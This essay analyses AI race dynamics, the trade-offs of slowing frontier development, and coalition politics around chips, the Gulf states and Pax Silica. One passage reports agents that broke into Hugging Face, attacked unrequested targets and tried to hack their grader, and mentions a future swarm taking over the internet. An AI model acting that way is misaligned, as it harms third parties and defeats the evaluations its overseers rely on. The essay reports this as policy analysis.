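In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple mathematical model of how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

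A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead of the next team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by going below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under s − D. If the follower stays behind, it gets s(1 − e), the leader's chance of success multiplied by what that success is worth to the follower. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

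s − D ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D is at least e.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to win, which gains it nothing because staying behind is also worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by staying behind. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%.

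Supporters can use this result to argue that doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety, up to the maximum, while critics can reply that halving the enmity does the same. Measures that create a lead can reduce safety if they also create hostility, as export controls may. If export controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to about 0.38, despite its larger lead.

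The paper's formulas also give the chance of disaster as calculated before anyone knows which team will lead. The figures below assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know no capabilities, including their own | Chance of disaster if teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
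| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Having fewer teams reduces the risk, which favours merging projects. More surprisingly, so does keeping teams ignorant of each other's progress, because a leader takes more risks when it knows a rival is close behind. Publishing careful measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models could therefore make a close race more dangerous. However, Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that would reduce enmity.

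The model leaves out a lot, including the possibility that the follower sabotages the leader or goes to war with it. Its units don't translate into months. It also assumes that all teams know how much risk they are taking, but a government that underestimated the danger would race even when racing was the wrong choice under the model.

The most important assumption here is that any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. Tegmark thinks nobody currently knows how to make AGI safe at any speed. If he is right, a leader gains nothing from building a little more carefully, and a lead helps only if the leader uses it to wait until someone finds a method.

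### Lock-in against loss of control

One reader of Tegmark's essay thought the real disagreement was over whether loss of control or lasting authoritarianism is the bigger danger. The reader put Amodei's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5–25%, and guessed that Amodei would put the chance of permanent authoritarian rule at 50–75% if nobody acted to prevent it. The reader suspected that people who are very worried about AI itself tend to reverse these estimates.

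A small calculation shows how such beliefs lead to different policies. The numbers are invented. Suppose that racing raises the chance that democracies lead from 0.5 to 0.9, but also raises the chance of losing control from 0.1 to 0.3. A future led by democracies is worth 1, a future without human control is worth 0, and a future under authoritarian leadership is worth v. The expected value is

(chance of keeping control) × (chance democracies lead + chance they don't × v).

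| Value of an authoritarian-led future (v) | Not racing | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.54 | 0.7 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.644 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.72 | 0.7 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.672 |

The two policies break even if an authoritarian-led future is worth about 47% as much as a democratic one. Racing is the better policy at 20% and the worse one at 60%. Two people who agree on every probability could therefore still disagree about racing, because one expects a permanent tyranny and the other expects a harsh regime that will eventually soften or fall.

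The probabilities matter just as much. If racing raised the chance of a democratic lead only to 0.7, it would be slightly worse than not racing (0.532 versus 0.54), even for someone who put v at 0.2. Even for someone who thought an authoritarian future was worth nothing, racing would be a mistake if it raised the chance of losing control above 0.5. Tegmark apparently puts the risk higher than that, since he considers it highly unlikely that anyone will find a way to control AGI in time.

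The value v equals 1 − e in the race model, where e is enmity. A government that values the rival's success at 0.2 has an enmity of 0.8, so the people with the most reason to race would also take the most risks in a close contest.

The calculation assumes that losing control is equally likely whoever leads. Amodei disputes this, writing in September 2026 that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". If he is right and, say, an authoritarian leader would lose control with probability 0.4 whether or not the coalition raced, then at v = 0.6 racing would score 0.666, against 0.63 for not racing.

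In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) objects that Amodei gives no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about alignment. He also thinks it "patently untrue" that American companies are careful about preventing misalignment, and notes that OpenAI had just admitted to six more examples of concerning behaviour by its models. Chinese developers might still be more careless than American ones, but showing this would require evidence from both countries.

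### Pledges and pauses in 2026

The supporters' reply also assumes that a leader would give up part of its lead. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

This is the same reasoning that Amodei applied to countries, and it exposes a gap in his argument. Competition inside the coalition can use up the time that the coalition's lead was supposed to provide. The competitor a company worries about is usually another American company. The United States may be half a year ahead of China, but Anthropic can't use that half-year on its own if OpenAI is only weeks behind.

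That summer, developers had strong reasons to slow down. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Other companies, including Anthropic, had similar but less serious incidents.

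OpenAI then suspended part of its training for two weeks in August and halted more of it in September after another incident. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Developers can evidently stop without an agreement when they are frightened enough. But these pauses were short, covered only part of each company's work, and came after something had gone wrong. The entente strategy needs a leader that will stop for months as a precaution while its competitors continue.

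### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He had argued for years that companies could be careful while moving fast, but now wrote that they must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

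He thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants developers to use the time to run their operations more carefully, improve alignment, learn what happens inside the models and test them for longer.

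Amodei doesn't want companies to stop training. His plan has three steps, which they need not take strictly in order:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each company gives a team of outsiders permanent access, much like that of employees, so that they can check whether it is following its own safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once, and OpenAI soon followed.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some kinds of agreement would be legally difficult without help from governments.
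3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step addresses competition inside the coalition, because companies that slow down together don't lose ground to each other. The first step makes an agreement to slow down credible, because each company could learn whether the others were keeping to it.

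In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei says that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies have, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if the slowdown lasted any longer. He wants to make a longer slowdown possible with measures that would slow China too: the chip controls and measures against copying that Anthropic had asked for in May, and better security at AI companies.

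These goals partly conflict. Amodei would like an extra year or two, but the measured lead is six to eight months. If every month of slowing shortens the lead by a month, the democracies can't gain even one year without a much larger lead or China's cooperation. The proposal may also make cooperation harder. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American hegemony.

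In his November follow-up, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that companies could not build AI safely.

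Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* supports much of the proposed law but finds no explanation of why Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, or why he would notice if he were wrong. Mowshowitz also reports that the embedded evaluators are not getting the full access that companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, embedding evaluators, the step meant to make the others verifiable, is already weaker than Amodei described.

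Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but he admits that a company at the front speeds up the whole field. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself. His objection matters less if Congress passes the law, because companies could abandon a voluntary slowdown when it became expensive.

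### What slowing down would cost

Alexander estimated in 2025 that safety rules would barely affect the American lead. The laws he considered, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mainly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report incidents. He put the testing cost at about $25 million per company, roughly a thousandth of what he expected GPT-6 to cost to train. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1% of training costs. He allowed another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. An American model that could have been 10 times as large as China's best would then be about 9.8 times its size.

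If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation of leads, a 2% increase in costs takes about three days off the lead. Selling advanced chips to China would shorten the lead far more. Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate that one proposed relaxation of export controls would have cut the American advantage in computing power to about 2 to 1. If the advantage fell to that level from 10 to 1, the US would lose about seven months, which is the entire measured lead.

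Alexander adds that the rules might even help the United States. Security requirements meant to stop an AI from escaping also keep out Chinese spies, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. A few cheap rules now might also prevent a much harsher reaction after an accident.

Losing three days would make little difference even on David Sacks's view that every month counts, so his view is a reason to oppose the rules only if they turn out to be much more expensive. Alexander accepts that ten rules, each adding 10% to training costs, might change the outcome of a close race. By the same formula, they would shorten the lead by about four months, which is more than half of it.

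Alexander's estimate covers paperwork and tests, but not the pacing Amodei is now asking for, which is meant to hold back progress itself. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that these stronger measures would set the US back less than many people expect, because Chinese developers depend so much on American ones. It compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They distill American models, adopt methods that American companies have already proved, and buy training data months later at a much lower price. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help, some of which it would lose if American developers slowed down.

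One way to slow down is to restrict what developers can use, such as their computing power or AI that automates AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. By the earlier formula, American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months of their lead. A limit on automated research could reduce the lead more, because the loss would grow every month if China used AI to speed up its research and the United States did not, while the loss from having fewer chips would stay roughly constant.

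Another way is to delay releases. If American companies held their new models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy them, and the true gap might not change. This option reduces the lead least, but it does little to prevent loss of control, because it delays only the dangers that come with release. A dangerous model kept in the laboratory can still cause harm, and it may be helping to build the next model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in a test.

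The argument about the cyclist also becomes weaker if the defences against copying work, because Chinese developers would then advance mainly on their own work and an American slowdown would no longer slow them down. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that copiers collect by 90–99%, although it expects copiers to find ways around them. If the safeguards hold, the American lead should also grow, which would give the United States more time to spend.

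Politicians won't use a lead to slow down unless they believe they have one. Qian finds that many Americans still think China is catching up or winning, even though Chinese models have consistently trailed in evaluations over the past year. Each new worry becomes a reason to get further ahead before regulating. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

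Trump's response to Amodei fits that description. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he rejected the slowdown, arguing that the United States had to keep its lead and that "whoever wins AI wins". Yet his administration has not done everything it could to widen that lead. In September, NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* noted that the administration was open to H200 sales and had not sanctioned companies it accused of copying American models. It is cautious partly because China can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones.

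## Choosing the members, including the Gulf monarchies

The United States cannot keep China behind in AI on its own. The Netherlands has to withhold its chipmaking machines, Malaysia has to police the chips that pass through it, and someone has to supply the minerals that China might stop selling. The coalition could choose members because they are democracies, which suits its stated purpose, or because they have something it needs. Usually the same countries qualify either way, but the Gulf monarchies qualify only on the second criterion, because they have plenty of energy and money but unelected rulers.

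### What the coalition needs and who has it

| What it needs | Who has it | What a democracies-only rule would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips | The Netherlands (ASML) | Nothing |
| Factories for advanced chips | Taiwan (TSMC), South Korea (Samsung) | Nothing |
| Fast memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung), the United States (Micron) | Nothing |
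| Minerals | China refines most rare earths; Indonesia, Australia, the Philippines and Kazakhstan have other important deposits | Kazakhstan |
| Energy | The United States, Canada, Norway, the Gulf states, Kazakhstan | The Gulf states and Kazakhstan |
| Capital | American companies and investors, Gulf state funds | The Gulf funds |
| Sites where a data centre can get power quickly | The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan | All three |

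Lithography, chip factories and memory are the hardest AI inputs to replace, and democracies dominate all of them. A rival to ASML or TSMC would take many years to build, whereas plenty of countries can install gas turbines and solar panels. A coalition of democracies would therefore already control what it most needs to deny China. The non-democracies mostly offer speed and money. Minerals are a harder case, because China dominates refining and the coalition can't be very choosy about other suppliers.

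### Amodei's conditions for membership

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, set out the democratic version in June 2026. He expects AI to become the main source of any country's military and economic power. A country three years behind, he writes, could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to form a coalition and keep making it more attractive to be inside and less attractive to be outside. Members would take on six commitments:

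1. Share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other, and deny them to adversaries.
2. Coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, so that companies face compatible standards.
3. Spread the economic benefits, for example by harmonising the approval of new medicines.
4. Defend each other with AI, including drones, cyberdefences and shared intelligence.
5. Reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home.
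6. Work together on unemployment and other economic shocks that can cross borders.

In 2024 Amodei asked countries to support the coalition's efforts to promote democracy, and he now also asks them to limit what their own governments can do. The coalition would start with democracies and gradually admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards, so he does not rule out admitting a monarchy.

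A Gulf monarchy would find it difficult to meet the standards, though. Amodei's safeguards include oversight of autonomous weapons by courts and legislatures, a ban on using such weapons at home, and a right to AI advice as good as the government's for anyone facing government action. A ruler who appoints the judges could formally accept all of this and lose very little power. The United States would not meet the standards today either, because Amodei also wants to stop governments from buying citizens' data in bulk and using it for surveillance, which he says American law still allows.

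He does not say who would judge whether a country met the standards, or how the coalition would expel one that stopped meeting them. He insists that every member would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would have most of its leverage before it admitted a country and supplied it with chips, because the country could keep using the chips after breaking its promises. If the coalition waits until then to ask for safeguards, it may never get them. The European Union has had a similar problem with governments that weakened their courts after joining.

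Another objection is that the coalition would leave out too many countries. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues that an engineered disease or an AI that nobody can control would not stop at the coalition's borders. Rules against such dangers need inspectors wherever the dangers are, and the consent of the countries that must obey them. Ryan points to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends. He complains that developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits, although weak health systems and poor cyberdefences leave many of them badly exposed.

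Ryan wants the United Nations to start work on verification before the next large advance in AI. He admits inspection is difficult. In 2001 the United States withdrew from a decade of negotiations on how to verify the ban on biological weapons. Ryan's objection is much stronger against Amodei's plan for managing risk than against the plan for chips. The United States belonged to NATO and the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the same time. A coalition could similarly withhold chips from China while agreeing with it on safeguards against engineered diseases.

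### Pax Silica

The US government has chosen its partners mainly for what they can supply. Its grouping, Pax Silica, aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven countries that signed the group's founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Most are established democracies, although one party has governed Singapore since independence. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026. By August there were 25 signatories, including India, Germany, the European Union and Kazakhstan.

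In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, presented it as part of winning the AI race. He wants the United States to have the best technology, to make American-led systems the global default, and to secure the supply chains behind them. At the launch, however, the State Department said the initiative was not meant to isolate any one country, according to VOA (2026).

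In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) says the statement commits them to favoring pro-growth policies over strict regulation. That commitment is hard to reconcile with Amodei's proposal, published the same month, that governments should test the most powerful models and be able to block them.

On 15 November, ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, in which the signatories agree on two things to protect:

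- *Sensitive technologies*: goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give hostile actors a significant military, intelligence or economic advantage if they stole or illegally acquired them.
- *Critical infrastructure*: the ports, energy supplies, communications and digital platforms on which AI supply chains depend.

The signatories call this protection a shared endeavour and resolve to set up working groups. The five proposed groups would cover policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure hubs, and the security of AI.

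These commitments are weak. The signatories promise to cooperate on enforcing their "respective policies", so each can keep its own export rules. The text doesn't name a hostile country, set a penalty or guarantee anyone chips. It also doesn't mention democracy or human rights, which presumably made it easier for Qatar and the UAE to sign. It covers part of the first of Amodei's six commitments and touches on the security side of the second.

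The Netherlands, which makes the best lithography machines, and Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, are both missing from the new declaration signed in San Francisco. The Netherlands belongs to Pax Silica, but neither it nor any other EU country signed the declaration. Taiwan takes part in Pax Silica without being a signatory. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, notes that critics also find Pax Silica unfocused and US-centric, and object to its exclusion of Canada and Mexico. He still considers it the best-placed body of its kind.

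Signing does not bring access to chips, either. Singapore was a founder and signed the new declaration, but the Commerce Department's rule of the same date generally requires a licence to send advanced chips there. Saudi Arabia has not signed the Pax Silica declaration, yet it has a large deal with Nvidia. Export licences are a better guide than declarations to which countries the United States trusts with computing power.

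### The Gulf agreements

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced what they called the largest AI data-centre project outside the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 1-gigawatt data centre within a planned 5-gigawatt campus, with the Emirati AI company G42 leading the work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centres and that the agreement included guarantees against diversion. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

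Saudi Arabia launched a state-backed AI company, Humain, during the same trip. Nvidia said it would supply Humain with 18,000 of its newest chips at first, and several hundred thousand over five years.

The companies still needed export licences. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the UAE might be allowed to import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. For G42, that was about a third of the yearly share it had hoped for. Licensing in stages lets the US government check on the first chips before it approves more, and keep some of the leverage it would lose by approving everything at once.

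The UAE's planned AI campus would use a lot of electricity for a small country. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reports that the UAE used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, of which its data centres used about 3. The campus's one-gigawatt first phase would use 8.8 terawatt-hours a year if it ran continuously, almost three times as much as all the existing data centres. The full campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours, equal to about a quarter of the country's 2025 consumption.

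To supply it, state-backed companies are building a $6.1 billion plant, due in 2027, with 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels and enough batteries to deliver 1 gigawatt day and night. They are also building a 1-gigawatt gas plant specifically for data centres. The state plans the power stations, the power lines and much of the demand together, so a developer can avoid the years-long wait for a grid connection that is common in the United States.

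Much less has been built. G42 and its American partners expected the first 200 megawatts, or 4% of the campus, to come online in 2026. As of late October, the rest of the first phase was going ahead, but its progress was unclear, and everything after it was still only planned. In Saudi Arabia, Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). The company said it was on schedule despite the war between the United States and Iran.

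The war has made the Gulf a riskier place to build. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and hit another in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming the Abu Dhabi project as a possible target. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* notes that the project is near an air base that hosts American troops. Officials now want to spread the project's data centres across the country, protect them with missile interceptors and put some underground. Each site would need its own power connection and cooling, and splitting up the chips makes them less useful for training large models. The redesign would therefore weaken the project's main advantages, cheap power and room for a very large number of chips in one place.

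### The arguments about the Gulf

The Gulf states would add a modest amount of electricity, though it is the first reason supporters give for including them. The National cites an estimate that by 2030, the world's data centres could need over 250 gigawatts more than grids can supply. The UAE's whole campus, if finished, would provide about 2% of that, and Humain's plans would add a little over 2%. The Gulf could also offer a few very large sites while developers elsewhere are waiting for power. Those sites would be very useful if powerful AI arrives within two or three years and the builders finish in time. So far, only the first 200 megawatts seem likely to be ready that soon.

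Money may be the stronger argument for including the Gulf monarchies. In a July 2025 message to Anthropic's staff, which Wired obtained, Amodei explained why the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He thought the region had easily $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier without it would be much harder. He admitted that the investments would probably enrich dictators and was unhappy about this, but he thought it very difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

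Amodei was willing to take Gulf money but still opposed building large training clusters in the Gulf, because they would put part of the AI supply chain in the hands of authoritarian governments. He wanted purely financial investments that gave the investors no control. But he recognised that even these could give them some influence, since a company that hopes its investors will invest again has a reason to keep them happy. A coalition that depends on Gulf funds to pay for its data centres has the same reason.

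Supporters also argue that if the United States turned the Gulf states away, they would go to China. This is not very convincing for chips at present, because China's own developers are short of them and Beijing could hardly equip a 5-gigawatt campus. The argument is more convincing for models, because anyone can download the Chinese ones. Despite the Saudi deal with Nvidia, Humain unveiled a platform in September built on a Chinese company's open model, according to Associated Press' *As the U.S. and China Form AI Blocs, Countries Are Increasingly Torn* (2026).

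The most serious argument against hosting data centres in the Gulf is that a host government could seize them. American operators can refuse a ruler's order, but his troops are closer to the data centres than American troops are. Amodei ranked this danger low in his January 2026 list of threats. The Gulf states do not develop frontier models, so they would depend on whatever models were running on the machines at the time of the seizure.

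A seized data centre would also fall behind. If the leading developers' computing power grows fivefold a year, as in the earlier calculation of leads, a cluster that matched theirs when its host seized it would have a fifth as much a year later. A year might still be long enough to do great harm, particularly if the host also got the weights of a frontier model. The coalition could reduce the danger by keeping its best models out of Gulf data centres and using the sites for ordinary commercial work, but the sites would then add less to its lead.

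Leakage is a slower form of the same problem. A Chinese company could rent the chips through an intermediary, or an employee could copy a model. Washington's November rule addresses the rentals. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) describes growing American concern about technology reaching adversaries, and Helberg's frequent praise for cooperation with the UAE. The case for trusting the Emiratis is that they now have far more to lose from a breach, because they would forfeit future chips that a large part of their economic planning depends on.

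Neither licences nor American operators would stop a Gulf government from using AI against its own people. Oil revenue already lets these rulers govern without relying much on taxpayers, and powerful AI could make them less dependent on officials and police too. That would be a smaller version of the authoritarian lock-in the coalition is supposed to prevent. Today's surveillance tools do not need frontier chips, so excluding the Gulf states would not prevent repression there. But including them without Amodei's safeguards would help equip their rulers, and neither the chip licences of November 2025 nor the San Francisco Declaration requires such safeguards.

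On the evidence so far, the case for taking Gulf money is stronger than the case for putting the most capable AI in the Gulf. The investment is available now, but most of the promised capacity has not been built, and the war has made that capacity more expensive and easier to lose.

### What allies worry about

Democratic allies worry about depending on American companies and on a US government that can cut off their access. In June 2026 an order barred foreign nationals, including those from allied countries, from two of Anthropic's models. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Associated Press, point out that even countries as large as Britain and Germany have no powerful frontier models of their own. Such countries may have to align with the United States to get chips and data centres, and their access still depends on "the whims of policymakers in Washington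 and Beijing".

A jointly owned project of the kind MacAskill proposes would give them votes, but Pax Silica does not. They can reduce their dependence in other ways. France is backing its own developer, Mistral, whose October 2026 model outperforms some advanced Chinese ones. Japan works closely with the United States on security and advanced chips, but a Japanese academic told the Associated Press that Japan will not reject cheaper Chinese models for lower-risk uses.

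The Dutch have a more direct conflict of interest. ASML sells to China, and some officials and people in the industry fear that further restrictions would damage the company. The United States gains computing power from an embargo, because it can buy the chips that China can't, while the Netherlands loses a customer. Critics elsewhere in the EU worry that membership in Pax Silica will limit their countries' freedom to set export controls.

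Members that supply land can have doubts too. The Philippines offered a 4,000-acre industrial zone. In May 2026 the head of the Philippine agency responsible said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity. He said his government had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said he wanted legal certainty for investors.

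### Countries that join both sides

China has its own grouping, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to create it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that twelve of the founders are in Asia and ten in Africa, and that the others include Russia, Brazil and Cuba. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says WAICO's purpose is international cooperation and the safe, fair development of AI for all humanity. Members are supposed to share experience and technology, coordinate their national strategies and run joint research.

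More countries signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, according to Fudan University (2026). Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports that the total has since reached 38. The founders included no G7 or EU country, as The Business Times' *Waico* notes. China has tried to change this by inviting the European Commission to join, according to a Brussels report relayed in Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*.

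WAICO cannot supply chips like Nvidia's, but it requires very little of its members, and China has other things to offer. China has given grants or loans for AI projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. Chinese developers also give away models that a poor country can run without permission from an American company. When reporters asked about the San Francisco Declaration, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI.

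Kazakhstan has joined both organisations. Its AI minister went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica and signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. The country has cheap electricity and minerals that AI hardware requires. It has a deal involving Nvidia for up to $10 billion of investment in a "data center valley", and it received a record $2.8 billion in Chinese direct investment in 2025. A former Kazakh diplomat told the Associated Press that "everyone is hedging". Indonesia, a WAICO founder with large deposits of nickel and copper, also wants to work with both sides, and Singapore says it is considering joining the Chinese body.

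The State Department has warned that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that promote a competing vision. This threat is difficult to carry out, because expelling Kazakhstan would push a supplier of minerals and electricity towards China, while ignoring its membership in a competing initiative would show Indonesia and Singapore that they can belong to both. The United States could instead overlook such memberships and make each shipment of chips depend on what a country does with its chips, including whom it rents them to. That would suit countries that want to hedge, but it would leave the coalition with customers who have no particular reason to take its side in a crisis.

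## Offering the benefits: American AI exports

Countries that hedge between the United States and China need a reason to prefer the coalition. Amodei would offer them a share in the benefits of powerful AI in return for help in promoting democracy. By benefits he mostly means what AI could produce, such as new medicines and faster growth in poor countries. Governments in 2026 are asking for more immediate things: chips, data centres and access to the best models.

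The coalition can ask a government to give up only as much as the difference in value between its offer and the next best one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American AI is worth 100 a year to a government and the best Chinese alternative is worth 80. The government will accept conditions if it values what it gives up at no more than 20. Promising not to pass chips on to China would be a very small loss, but a ruler might consider independent courts a loss of far more than 20. The coalition can therefore ask for more when it has a long lead, and less when a free Chinese model is nearly as good.

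### The nuclear bargain of 1953

Amodei compares his offer to share AI's benefits to Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953. Nephew and Bowen (2025) explain in *Updating the 'Atoms for Peace' bargain for the new nuclear age* that the speech dealt with the danger of nuclear war and of more countries getting the bomb. Eisenhower wanted the nuclear powers to give uranium to an international agency, which would supply it for medicine, farming and electricity.

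In the wider bargain, as Hatz describes it in *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, countries would get civilian nuclear technology and expertise if they accepted international oversight and limits on weapons work. It was also a Cold War strategy to strengthen American technological leadership and contain Soviet influence. The United States soon signed agreements with dozens of countries, supplied research reactors and trained foreign scientists.

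The bargain led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Its safeguards work like an audit. A reactor's operator records how much uranium and plutonium it holds, and inspectors measure the material, seal containers and check whether anything is missing. At first, inspectors could visit only the facilities covered by a particular agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliged members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material.

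India received its first large research reactor before these safeguards existed. Canada agreed to supply it in the mid-1950s, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes only, but neither supplier secured a right to inspect. Indian engineers extracted plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel in a plant they had built themselves, and in May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with that plutonium. The government called this a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking its promise.

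Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but India still had the reactor and the knowledge. The main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions, and in 1978 Congress barred most American nuclear exports to countries that did not allow inspections of all their nuclear facilities.

India was an extreme case of a general problem. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, trade under Atoms for Peace sped up the spread of plants that could make fuel for bombs. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that every country physically able to build nuclear weapons had so far done so. Few countries have built them since. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and many more could have built them.

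Suppliers' leverage was part of the reason. In the mid-1970s the United States got South Korea to give up a French plant for extracting plutonium, partly by threatening to end civilian nuclear cooperation. But South Korea also relied on American troops for its defence, so it is hard to say how much the nuclear benefits contributed.

### What carries over to AI

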